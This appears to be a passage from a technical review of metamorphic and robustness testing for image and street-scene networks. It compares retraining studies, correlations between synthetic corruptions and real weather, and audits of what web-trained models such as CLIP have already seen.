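Retraining does fix the failures found in testing. Epoch's error in synthetic rain fell by almost half, and it also did slightly better on clear images. A manufacturer would presumably prefer the retrained network. Some studies also use unaltered images to test whether retraining brings benefits beyond the transformation.

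Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, pasted an extra object into photographs, away from the existing objects. Their test checks whether a detector finds the same objects as before, ignoring the new one. Across eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 38,345 of 292,206 test images revealed errors. In one image, a detector stopped detecting a cyclist and several cars after another vehicle was added.

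For the retraining experiment, the researchers trained a small detector on 900 street photographs from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. Pasting objects into these photographs produced 18,707 images on which the detector failed. The researchers then continued training it in three ways, each for 10,000 steps, and tested each resulting detector on 100 unedited photographs from the collection's separate evaluation set.

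| Images in the additional training | Mean average precision on unedited photographs |
|---|---|
| The 900 originals | 9.3 |
| The originals and 900 synthetic images that had caused failures | 10.5 |
| The originals and 900 synthetic images not selected for failures | 8.6 |

This design avoids the circularity in DeepTest's experiment because the test photographs contain no pasted objects. It also includes a control that DeepTest's experiment lacked, a detector trained for longer on only the original images. The comparison with unselected images suggests that choosing failing images mattered, not just enlarging the training set.

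The evidence is still weak because all three detectors have very low scores out of 100, the test has only 100 photographs, and Wang and Su report one training run for each option. They also gave each synthetic image the labels of its original photograph. If this left the pasted object unlabelled, the training penalised the detector for finding it.

Wang and Su don't report how often the retrained detector violates the insertion relation, so their result is evidence of better general detection but doesn't show that retraining fixed the original fault.

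Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, also tested on unedited images. They propose using metamorphic relations to add knowledge during training as well as to test the network. For example, training on a picture of an animal and its mirror image teaches the network that both show the same species.

To test the idea, they replaced some MNIST training digits with transformed copies of other digits, keeping the number of training images the same. They used five relations, one at a time: rotation, shifting, scaling, mirroring and elastic distortion. They mirrored only 0, 1 and 8, which stay the same in a mirror. For each relation, they report a setting at which the new network beat the ordinary one on unedited digits by a statistically significant margin.

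The comparison between the two kinds of data is fair because the training sets are equal, but the reported settings differ between relations. Transformed copies made up 6% of 1,500 training images for rotation and 3% of 15,000 for shifting. If the researchers tried several settings and reported the best, some of the significant results could be due to chance. The experiment measures accuracy on ordinary digits, so it doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar changes.

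### Testing across different transformations

Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, ran the kind of cross-test that the earlier retraining studies lacked. They worked with a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph. Their tool, SegRMT, uses a genetic algorithm to search for damaging combinations of noise, blanked-out regions, faulty image lines and missing colours. The algorithm keeps the most effective combinations, then mixes and mutates them to make new ones. A limit on total distortion is meant to keep the pictures recognisable.

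Mzoughi and colleagues compared SegRMT with three standard attacks, FGSM, PGD and C&W. These attacks calculate harmful changes to an image using the network's gradients, which measure how its error responds to each pixel. They retrained a separate copy of the network on images from each method, then tested every copy on the images from all the methods. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions, in percent. The PGD figures are for the 10-step version.

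| Network | Clean | SegRMT | C&W | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 79.4 | 6.4 | 21.7 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Retrained on SegRMT | 77.4 | 53.8 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 45.0 |
| Retrained on C&W | 76.9 | 9.8 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| Retrained on FGSM | 76.8 | 10.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Retrained on PGD | 76.5 | 4.0 | 72.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |

The network retrained on FGSM does well on all three standard attacks, two of which were not used in its training, but it scores only 10.0 on SegRMT. The three attacks behave like a single transformation family, so a tester who used only them might wrongly conclude that the repair was general.

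Retraining on SegRMT transfers much better, raising the score on FGSM from 11.3 to 49.5 and on C&W from 21.7 to 68.0. This is good evidence that retraining on one kind of failure can help with others. Rerunning only the SegRMT test couldn't have provided this evidence.

However, each column appears to use a fixed set of images made to fool the original network. A new search aimed at a retrained network might find failures missing from these sets. Mzoughi and colleagues also say that SegRMT's images simulate real-world distortions more accurately than those from the other attacks, but they tested only clean photographs and artificially altered ones.

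Scoring familiar and unfamiliar transformations separately can change which training method looks best. *AutoJoin* (2022), which trains steering networks on altered images, reports separate scores for combined perturbations and for unseen ones. In one experiment, leaving out changes to hue, saturation and brightness improved accuracy on the combined perturbations by 4.26 points but reduced it on the unseen ones by 3.67 points.

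### A different simulator as the final test

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) retrained two systems on images altered by simple filters, such as noise, blur, fog and snow. They then tested both systems in weather produced by different software, a game engine that drew it as part of a three-dimensional scene.

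One system labelled the pixels of computer-generated street scenes. It trained first on three scenes in clear weather, then briefly on filtered images of a fourth, and was tested on a fifth. The other system steered a simulated car, and the researchers used different roads for training, retraining and testing. The table shows the first system's average overlap with the correct regions, from 0 to 1, and the number of test drives in which the second system's car left its lane.

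| Rendered condition | Overlap, before → after | Lane departures, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 → 0.718 | 5 → 3 |
| Fog | 0.365 → 0.520 | 12 → 6 |
| Rain | 0.385 → 0.650 | 8 → 3 |
| Snow | not tested | 9 → 3 |

The filters include fog and snow, so those conditions are partly familiar to the retrained model. None of the filters imitates rain specifically, yet the larger gain in overlap was in rain. Of these retraining experiments, this one gives the best evidence that retraining with simple filters can help a model handle weather from a different source.

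Part of the gain probably comes from the additional scenes and roads, because both systems also improved in clear weather. Lambertenghi and colleagues report no control trained on the same extra scenes without filters. As a rough correction, subtracting the clear-weather gain of 0.055 leaves gains of 0.10 in fog and 0.21 in rain, which are still substantial.

A simulator rendered the driving conditions that the paper calls "real weather scenarios". The experiment shows transfer from one simulation to another, which is harder than passing the original test again, but it doesn't establish how either system would perform on camera footage of real weather.

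### The protocols side by side

| Study | Transformations used for retraining | Final test | Source images kept apart? | Real-condition test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Synthetic rain and fog | The same, plus clear originals | Doubtful: random split of one recording | No |
| Wang and Su | Object insertion | Unedited photographs | Yes | No separate set for any condition |
| Chen, Poon and colleagues | Five changes to digits, one at a time | Unedited digits | Yes | No |
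| Ahuja and colleagues | Rotation, shifting, shearing, zooming | The same, plus unedited digits | Yes | No |
| Mostafa and colleagues | Relations that the network failed | The same pool of relations, plus an accuracy test | Yes | No |
| Mzoughi and colleagues | One method of altering images at a time | All the methods, plus clean images | Yes | No |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | Image filters, including fog and snow | Weather rendered by a game engine | Yes | No |

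Most of the studies use different source images for retraining and testing, as good practice in machine learning requires, but fewer use different transformations. Only Mzoughi and colleagues (2025) and Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) report how retraining on altered images from one source affects performance on those from another.

More recent work doesn't necessarily separate the augmentations used for training from those used for testing. To build a test suite for image search, De Silva and colleagues collected 50 techniques from 56 papers on augmentation. They included only papers that measured how an augmentation affects a model's performance. The tests therefore come largely from research on how to train models, and a developer who follows that research may already have trained with many of the same techniques. De Silva and colleagues applied the tests to two ready-made models. One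 was Amazon's closed Titan model, and an outside tester can't readily find out which of the 50 techniques Amazon used to train it.

There is also a practical reason the table includes no real weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that test sets recorded in bad weather are still fairly small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 real images. Even if a retrained detector made no errors on them, its error rate in similar fog could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/N rule.

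## Comparisons of synthetic test scores with results on real images

The retraining studies left out real weather, partly because test photographs of it are scarce. Other researchers have scored many already trained networks on both synthetic corruptions and unedited photographs to check whether the networks that do well on one test also do well on the other. If they do, an engineer could use the synthetic test in place of photographs taken in fog. Large comparisons from 2020, 2021 and 2025 reached conflicting conclusions, in large part because they used different real images and treated ordinary accuracy differently.

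### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. These included the ImageNet-C corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven *natural distribution shifts*, which are differences between training and test images that arise in real photographs rather than from editing. One of the seven was ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. Networks do worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original, although people do about equally well on both.

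A more accurate network tends to do better on every test set, so a high score on difficult images may only reflect high accuracy in general. Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore measure *effective robustness*, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

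ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the acc₂ expected of an ordinary network with the same acc₁. To estimate β, they rescaled both accuracies to stretch the ends of the range, then fitted a line to 78 networks trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness.

A large Noisy Student network, for example, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts that a network this accurate will score 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 8.6 points. Noisy Student scored 80.8%, a loss of only 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

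A network with positive effective robustness can still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary network. On a video test that counts the worst answer among neighbouring frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the same test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy on shifted data, which they call relative robustness.

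### Weak correlations on ImageNetV2

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for the 78 ordinary networks, which left little for robustness to explain. Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness to synthetic corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for the other networks, which had special training, a modified design or extra data. The correlation was only 0.24, so the first accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the second.

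The result was different for some of the other natural shifts.

| Real images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original test set | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet, objects in a variety of scenes | −0.01 |
| Frames from ImageNet's video collection | 0.61 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

Video frames often contain motion blur and compression damage, so they probably resemble the synthetic corruptions more than the photographs in ImageNetV2 do. Consistent with this, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points. Taori and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and they note that similar gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

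"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" concludes that synthetic measures are "at most weakly predictive" of robustness on the natural shifts available at the time. The paper leaves open that some synthetic tests may be useful, because an average over many corruptions can hide one that predicts well. Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always work. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

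### Real blur, artwork and foreign storefronts

A year later, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), using four new datasets. One of these, Real Blurry Images, comes closest to a direct check of ImageNet-C. To build it, they searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and kept 1,000 photographs from 100 classes.

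Larger networks, added attention layers, more training data and varied augmentation had all helped on ImageNet-C, and all of them also helped on the real blurry photographs. A network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error. This is good evidence that synthetic blur scores can track performance on real blur, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that neither augmentation method uses ImageNet-C's corruptions. However, with only 1,000 photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the test can confirm large differences between networks but can't reliably rank similar ones.

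The largest dataset for ImageNet classifiers in "The Many Faces of Robustness" is ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Network | Ordinary photographs, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
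| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. This refutes the claim that synthetic augmentation never helps with natural shifts. Simple speckle noise cut the error by only 1.8 points. Hendrycks and colleagues think varied augmentation works here because it distorts texture, which makes a network rely less on it. That would help the network recognize a cartoon dog, which has a dog's shape but not the texture of its fur.

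The same methods did little to help networks classify images from a new country. The researchers trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View images of storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of new images from these countries and 56.7% of images from France. AugMix reduced the French error to 55.4%, while speckle noise, DeepAugment and a method that repaints images in artistic styles all raised it slightly. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, and none of these augmentations imitates those differences.

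In the fourth dataset, of clothing photographs, some of the clothes were partly hidden, a condition that Random Erasing imitates quite directly. On heavily hidden clothes, Random Erasing raised the score only from 41.2 to 42.6 out of 100. Repainting the images in artistic styles, which hides nothing, instead raised it to 43.2. A transformation that seems to copy the real condition can therefore help less than one that doesn't.

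### Real weather in street scenes

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the most relevant comparison for the street detector in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They studied networks that label every pixel of a street photograph. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

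For the synthetic test, the researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the middle of five severity levels, to the Cityscapes validation images. For the real test, they used ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. ACDC is a *real-condition test set*, meaning a camera recorded the images under the actual condition. The score in both tests was the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions.

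The table gives the correlations across networks. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the 26 combinations of design and backbone listed for Cityscapes are independent. (A backbone is the part of a network that extracts features from the image.) Many of them share a design or a backbone, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
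|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Scores on synthetic snow predicted results in real snow very well, even though the synthetic version doesn't look much like real snow to a person. Scores on synthetic fog predicted results in real fog badly, and less well than scores from the frost function, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image. With so few networks, the difference between frost and fog could be due to chance, but the difference between snow and fog probably isn't. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness function makes images lighter.

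Agnihotri and colleagues emphasise the average and conclude that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which presents the benchmarking software used for the study, repeats this conclusion. The study's results for fog and night don't support it. For example, the networks' ranking in synthetic fog predicted little about their ranking in real fog.

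Even a correlation of 1 between synthetic and real scores would only show that the two tests rank the networks in the same order. If every network lost 40 points in real snow and 10 in synthetic snow, the correlation could still be perfect, but the synthetic test would greatly understate the loss in real snow.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The results disagree partly because Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy before calculating their correlations, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. If networks with higher ordinary accuracy do better on everything, raw scores on synthetic and real images will correlate even when the synthetic corruptions provide no information beyond that accuracy.

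A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Let r(s, w) be the correlation between the synthetic score and the score in real weather, and let r(s, a) and r(w, a) be the correlations of these scores with ordinary accuracy. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of ordinary accuracy is

[r(s, w) − r(s, a) × r(w, a)] / √[(1 − r(s, a)²) × (1 − r(w, a)²)]

Suppose that both scores correlate with ordinary accuracy at 0.87, which is an invented figure. The reported 0.759 then shrinks to

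(0.759 − 0.757) / 0.243 ≈ 0.01

so synthetic corruptions would add almost nothing to what the ordinary test had already shown. If both correlations were 0.7 instead, 0.53 would remain. The published average fits either case. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* gives some reason to expect a common cause. On another dataset, networks with a transformer backbone did much better on corrupted images than those with the older convolutional kind, and slightly better on ordinary ones. Part of the 0.759 may therefore reflect a difference between two generations of design.

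Whether to apply the control depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two finished detectors wants the one that works better in fog, even if its advantage comes from general accuracy. A researcher testing whether a training method makes networks robust needs the control.

The choice of real images matters at least as much. The photographs in ImageNetV2 are not unusually foggy, blurred or noisy, so accuracy on them reveals little about how well a network copes with blur. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an analysis of statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was built, which estimates that correcting for them would reduce the usual drop in accuracy from between 11 and 14 points to 3.6. If that estimate is right, much of the drop is not caused by harder images.

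Results for DeepAugment with AugMix depend strongly on the test set. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for this combination, but only −0.08 on ImageNetV2 for a ResNet-50 trained with it. The two groups therefore agree about the results on ImageNet-R and disagree mainly about how far results on one kind of natural shift generalize to others.

How closely the synthetic condition resembles the real one explains many of the remaining differences. Scores on synthetic blur tracked scores on real blur, and no blur, noise or repainting helped with French storefronts. But the results for snow and fog show that visual similarity, as judged by people, is a poor guide. A synthetic condition can stand in for a real one only if both cause the same networks to fail, and checking this requires at least some real images.

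The studies also used different networks, which matters for circularity. Taori and colleagues included 14 ResNet-50s they had trained on one or more of the synthetic test corruptions. Such networks can score well on a corruption without being robust to anything else, which would tend to weaken the overall correlation between synthetic and real-image scores. The two later studies, which found closer agreement, mostly used networks without such training.

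### What the 2025 networks had trained on

Agnihotri and colleagues don't list the augmentations used to train their networks, but their software is a strong clue. Their benchmark builds on MMSegmentation, a public library of segmentation networks and training recipes. The example recipe for Cityscapes in the library's *Tutorial 1* resizes each photograph, crops it at random, mirrors half of the photographs and applies a "photometric distortion", which randomly changes brightness, contrast and colour. The recipe adds no fog, snow, frost, blur or noise.

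The recipe is for one design, PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, and recipes for other designs may differ. It also overlaps with two of the 15 test corruptions, brightness and contrast. This could have made the brightness test slightly less informative, because networks that have all been trained on a corruption tend to get similar scores. But a simpler explanation for the low correlation is that the brightness test lightens images, while night scenes are dark.

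The correlations of 0.867 for snow and 0.759 overall therefore probably describe networks that had never seen synthetic weather in training. They are a reasonable basis for predicting how another such network will perform, but a poor one if the developer used the snow function in training, because doing so changes the process that produced the correlation.

### How training on a proxy can break its correlation

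A simple model shows what can happen. Let s be a network's score in synthetic fog and w its score in real fog, each measured from the average:

s = g + u + e₁

w = g + λu + e₂

Here g is general robustness, which helps in both kinds of fog. The gain from training on the fog function is u, and λ is the share of it that carries over to real fog. The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for everything that affects only one of the two scores.

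Suppose that g has a standard deviation of 5 points across networks, and that e₁ and e₂ each have one of 2.5 points. If nobody trains on the fog function, u is 0 for every network and the correlation is 25 / 31.25 = 0.80. The synthetic test is then a fairly good proxy. Now suppose that developers train on the function to varying degrees, so that u has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to g. The correlation becomes

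(25 + 100λ) / √[131.25 × (31.25 + 100λ²)]

| Share of the training gain that carries over (λ) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No training on the fog function | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

Training on the proxy doesn't always break the correlation. If half of the gain carries over, the correlation rises, because training makes some networks much better in both kinds of fog. But the old relationship can still overstate the improvement in real fog. Before the training, each extra point in synthetic fog went with 0.8 points in real fog, so we would expect a 20-point gain to come with an improvement of 16. If the gain comes from training, the improvement in real fog is only 10 points when λ is 0.5, and zero when λ is 0.

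The synthetic scores alone can't determine λ, because λ appears only in the equation for real fog. Neither can a published correlation if the networks behind it never trained on the function. The model also leaves out the case where every developer trains until the synthetic score reaches its ceiling. All the detectors would then pass, and the small differences between their scores would be mostly noise.

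Taori and colleagues' 14 corruption-trained networks come close to a real test of this argument. Several are listed below with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained in the same way. Accuracy is in percent and effective robustness is in percentage points.

| Trained on | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 |
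| Brightness | 75.3 | 43.9 | −0.28 |
| Saturation | 74.9 | 42.4 | −0.27 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.21 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |
| Fog | 71.8 | 37.9 | −0.83 |

Training on four of the test corruptions raised the average corruption score by almost 10 points, but it raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.4 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4. ImageNetV2 accuracy follows ordinary accuracy closely, so this network almost certainly did worse on ImageNetV2 than the ordinary one, and an assessor who looked only at the corruption scores would have picked the wrong network for these photographs.

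Of all the synthetic tests, robustness to brightness had the highest correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56 on the published ImageNet-C files. (It was 0.34 when the researchers applied the function directly, without saving the images as JPEGs first.) But training on brightness changed effective robustness by less than a tenth of a point. Saturation had a correlation of 0.55, and training on it had just as little effect. Taori and colleagues conclude that these relationships are not causal.

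These are single training runs, and ImageNetV2 doesn't isolate brightness or any other corruption, so the results can't show how much training on synthetic fog helps in real fog. The YouTube frames are also a counterexample, because training on the same four corruptions raised accuracy on them by 5.0 points. In the model, λ seems to be near zero for one set of real images and well above zero for another, and nobody could have inferred either value from the synthetic scores.

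### Training on synthetic weather and testing on real weather

To estimate λ for fog, a researcher would train two otherwise identical detectors, one with synthetic fog and one without, and test each in synthetic and real fog. If training with synthetic fog raised the synthetic score by 30 points and the real score by 6, λ would be 0.2. Recent studies include parts of this experiment.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, used a more realistic fog generator than the one in ImageNet-C. Their generator estimates the distance to each part of the scene from a single photograph, so the fog can thicken with distance. They trained detectors first on this synthetic fog and then on real fog, and compared them with detectors trained on real fog alone.

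With the standard settings for the second stage, detectors trained on synthetic fog performed worse than those trained without it. Raising the learning rate tenfold, which lets a network change faster, reduced the harm. In the best case, it produced a gain of 0.0117 in mean average precision over training on real fog alone, or about 1.2 points on a scale of 100. A plausible explanation is that the detectors had learned some patterns from the synthetic fog that they needed to unlearn. The gain is small, but these detectors were also trained on real fog, and synthetic fog might help more when a developer has no real fog data.

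*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) trains detectors on photographs that an image generator has edited, following written instructions, to show different weather. The final test uses real photographs from ACDC, with 250 each for rain, fog, night and snow. The test therefore doesn't reuse the generator, and the separate sets can show whether training helps in one kind of weather but not in another. The generator sometimes added things that were not in the original photograph, and these errors had to be corrected. An added car, for example, would have no label in the training data.

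Making synthetic images more realistic does not by itself show that scores on them predict results on real images. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, matches its synthetic rain and snow to real photographs by requiring two image statistics to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real examples for each kind of weather. It states that this checks appearance, not whether the ranking of networks carries over to real weather.

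*FogDrive* (2026) contains about 133,000 frames from a driving simulator, with the same scenes in clear air and at several densities of fog. One experiment removed the fog from pictures before running a detector, and two standard measures of picture quality, PSNR and SSIM, did not predict how well the detector did. Training on several densities of fog worked better than training on one, but all the experiments used simulated fog.

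None of these studies uses failure records from a deployed system, and such records would rarely isolate the effect of training on synthetic fog. As *FogDrive* explains, real fog comes with changes in lighting, traffic and scenery, researchers can't control its density, and there is usually no clear picture of the same scene for comparison. Drivers also slow down in fog, and a manufacturer may update the software between one foggy season and the next. Any of these changes could explain a fall in missed pedestrians after an update.

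A manufacturer could avoid most of these problems by replaying recordings. It would train two versions of its detector that differ only in the synthetic fog used in training, run both on the same foggy drives from its fleet, and have people label the pedestrians in a random sample of frames. Light, traffic and fog density would then be the same for both versions, so the difference in missed pedestrians would measure the effect of the synthetic fog on those roads.

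## Audits showing that web-trained models have already seen the test corruptions

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the transformations in the training pipeline and could list them. Many developers now adapt a network that another organisation trained on images scraped from the web. People often upload blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so such a network may have learned to handle blur even if no engineer put a blur function in its training pipeline. A company that builds a street detector on it may not know which of the test's transformations were already in the network's training data.

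A common starting point is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note that many models of this kind come with little information about their training data or augmentation. They test such models with the "label flip probability", the share of transformed images that a classifier labels differently from the originals. This is the violation rate of an invariance relation, so measuring it requires no correct labels. They choose the transformations by giving the language model GPT-4o a fixed list of corruptions and a description of the intended use, such as driving or satellite imaging. GPT-4o consistently picked brightness, contrast and rotation. Web photographs vary widely in brightness and contrast, so the network's training data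 probably already covered at least part of such a test.

Not knowing what a network has seen weakens a pass. In the invented example with Bayes' theorem, the probability that a detector is robust after a pass was 0.67 if it had never trained on the test's function and 0.31 if it had. Suppose the assessor can't tell which case applies and puts the chance of earlier exposure at 80%. A detector that isn't robust then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and

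P(robust | pass) = 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.7 × 0.76) ≈ 0.35

Training on web photographs has one advantage over augmentation because photographs of foggy streets show real fog rather than a simulation. A network that learned from them may well handle real fog, which is what the buyer wants. But its score on common corruptions would still be weak evidence of how well it handles conditions that are rare online.

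### Looking for the corruptions in LAION

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so researchers study LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched it for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found images with similar damage and give examples from all four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital). The examples show that the collection contains such images, but not how common they are or how much a network learns from them.

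For a broader comparison, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two image collections are in a network's feature space:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features in each collection vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, a new benchmark that Li and colleagues designed to be unfamiliar.

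This evidence is indirect. The features came from a network trained in the same way as CLIP, and another network might give different distances. A more serious problem is that FID compares whole collections, while a network can learn a corruption from a small share of examples, as Mintun and colleagues found. If 1% of LAION-400M were blurred, those 4 million images would hardly change the average.

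For the same reason, a distance of 70 doesn't rule out that LAION contains pictures like those in the new benchmark. Two of the new distortions resemble photomosaics and "glitch art", which are established genres online. Searching LAION for the images nearest to the benchmark's, an approach similar to the minimal sample distance, would be a more direct check.

### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five strengths, to photographs from the ImageNet validation set:

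- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a patch of another photograph that has a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and similar figures.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
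- Luminance Checkerboard makes the cells of a grid alternately lighter and darker.

The task is again to sort each picture into one of 16 everyday categories. The 273 photographs in each category yield just over 131,000 distorted images in total.

Li and colleagues tested 58 networks and found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even at the highest strength, while on LAION-C it fell much more steeply. They take the greater difficulty as further evidence that the new distortions are unfamiliar. This argument is weak because they chose the distortions partly for their difficulty. They started with a larger pool, found that networks performed well on the simpler ones, and set the highest strength so that either people or a standard network would do no better than guessing. At that strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, which would be hard for a network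 no matter how many stickers were in its training images. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem in ImageNet-C-bar by matching its difficulty to that of ImageNet-C.

The two benchmarks also rank networks in a broadly similar order. Among 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation (tau) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the benchmarks agree on which network is better in about 83% of pairs. ImageNet-C therefore still provides some information about web-trained networks, although part of the agreement may come from differences in general accuracy.

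### Training on the exact distortions

A very low score could mean that the distortion has destroyed the picture. To check, Li and colleagues took a large network trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 distorted images, which they made by applying the six LAION-C functions to ImageNet training photographs. The table shows its accuracy on the benchmark, averaged over the five distortion strengths.

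| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8% | 99.2% |

At the highest strength of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. (The separate results by strength for Stickers and Geometric Shapes don't average to the figures in the table, so the exact gains for those two are less certain.)

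Li and colleagues ran the experiment to measure how much usable information the distorted pictures retain, and they do not call the result robustness. They think the fine-tuned network probably relies on "spurious" features that people would not use. They regard its scores as an upper limit that no ordinary network should be expected to reach, and they ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

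The experiment also clearly demonstrates circularity. The training and test photographs were different, accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed, and an assessor who saw only the "after" column would have concluded that the network copes extremely well with strange images. Because the network trained on all six distortions together, the results can't show whether learning five of them would have helped with the sixth.

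### Networks that match or beat people

The networks' results are much more encouraging without this fine-tuning. For comparison, 19 students in a darkened cabin viewed distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and then had 2 seconds to choose a category, giving 11,400 answers in total. The last column below shows the best of the 16 networks that have detailed results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network |
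|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best networks roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and far outperformed them on the others. In 2018, by contrast, even the most broadly trained networks of Geirhos and colleagues failed on an unfamiliar kind of noise. The newer networks' training data probably didn't include most of these distortions, so prior exposure can't easily explain their success. Broad training seems to make networks robust to conditions well beyond those in the training data.

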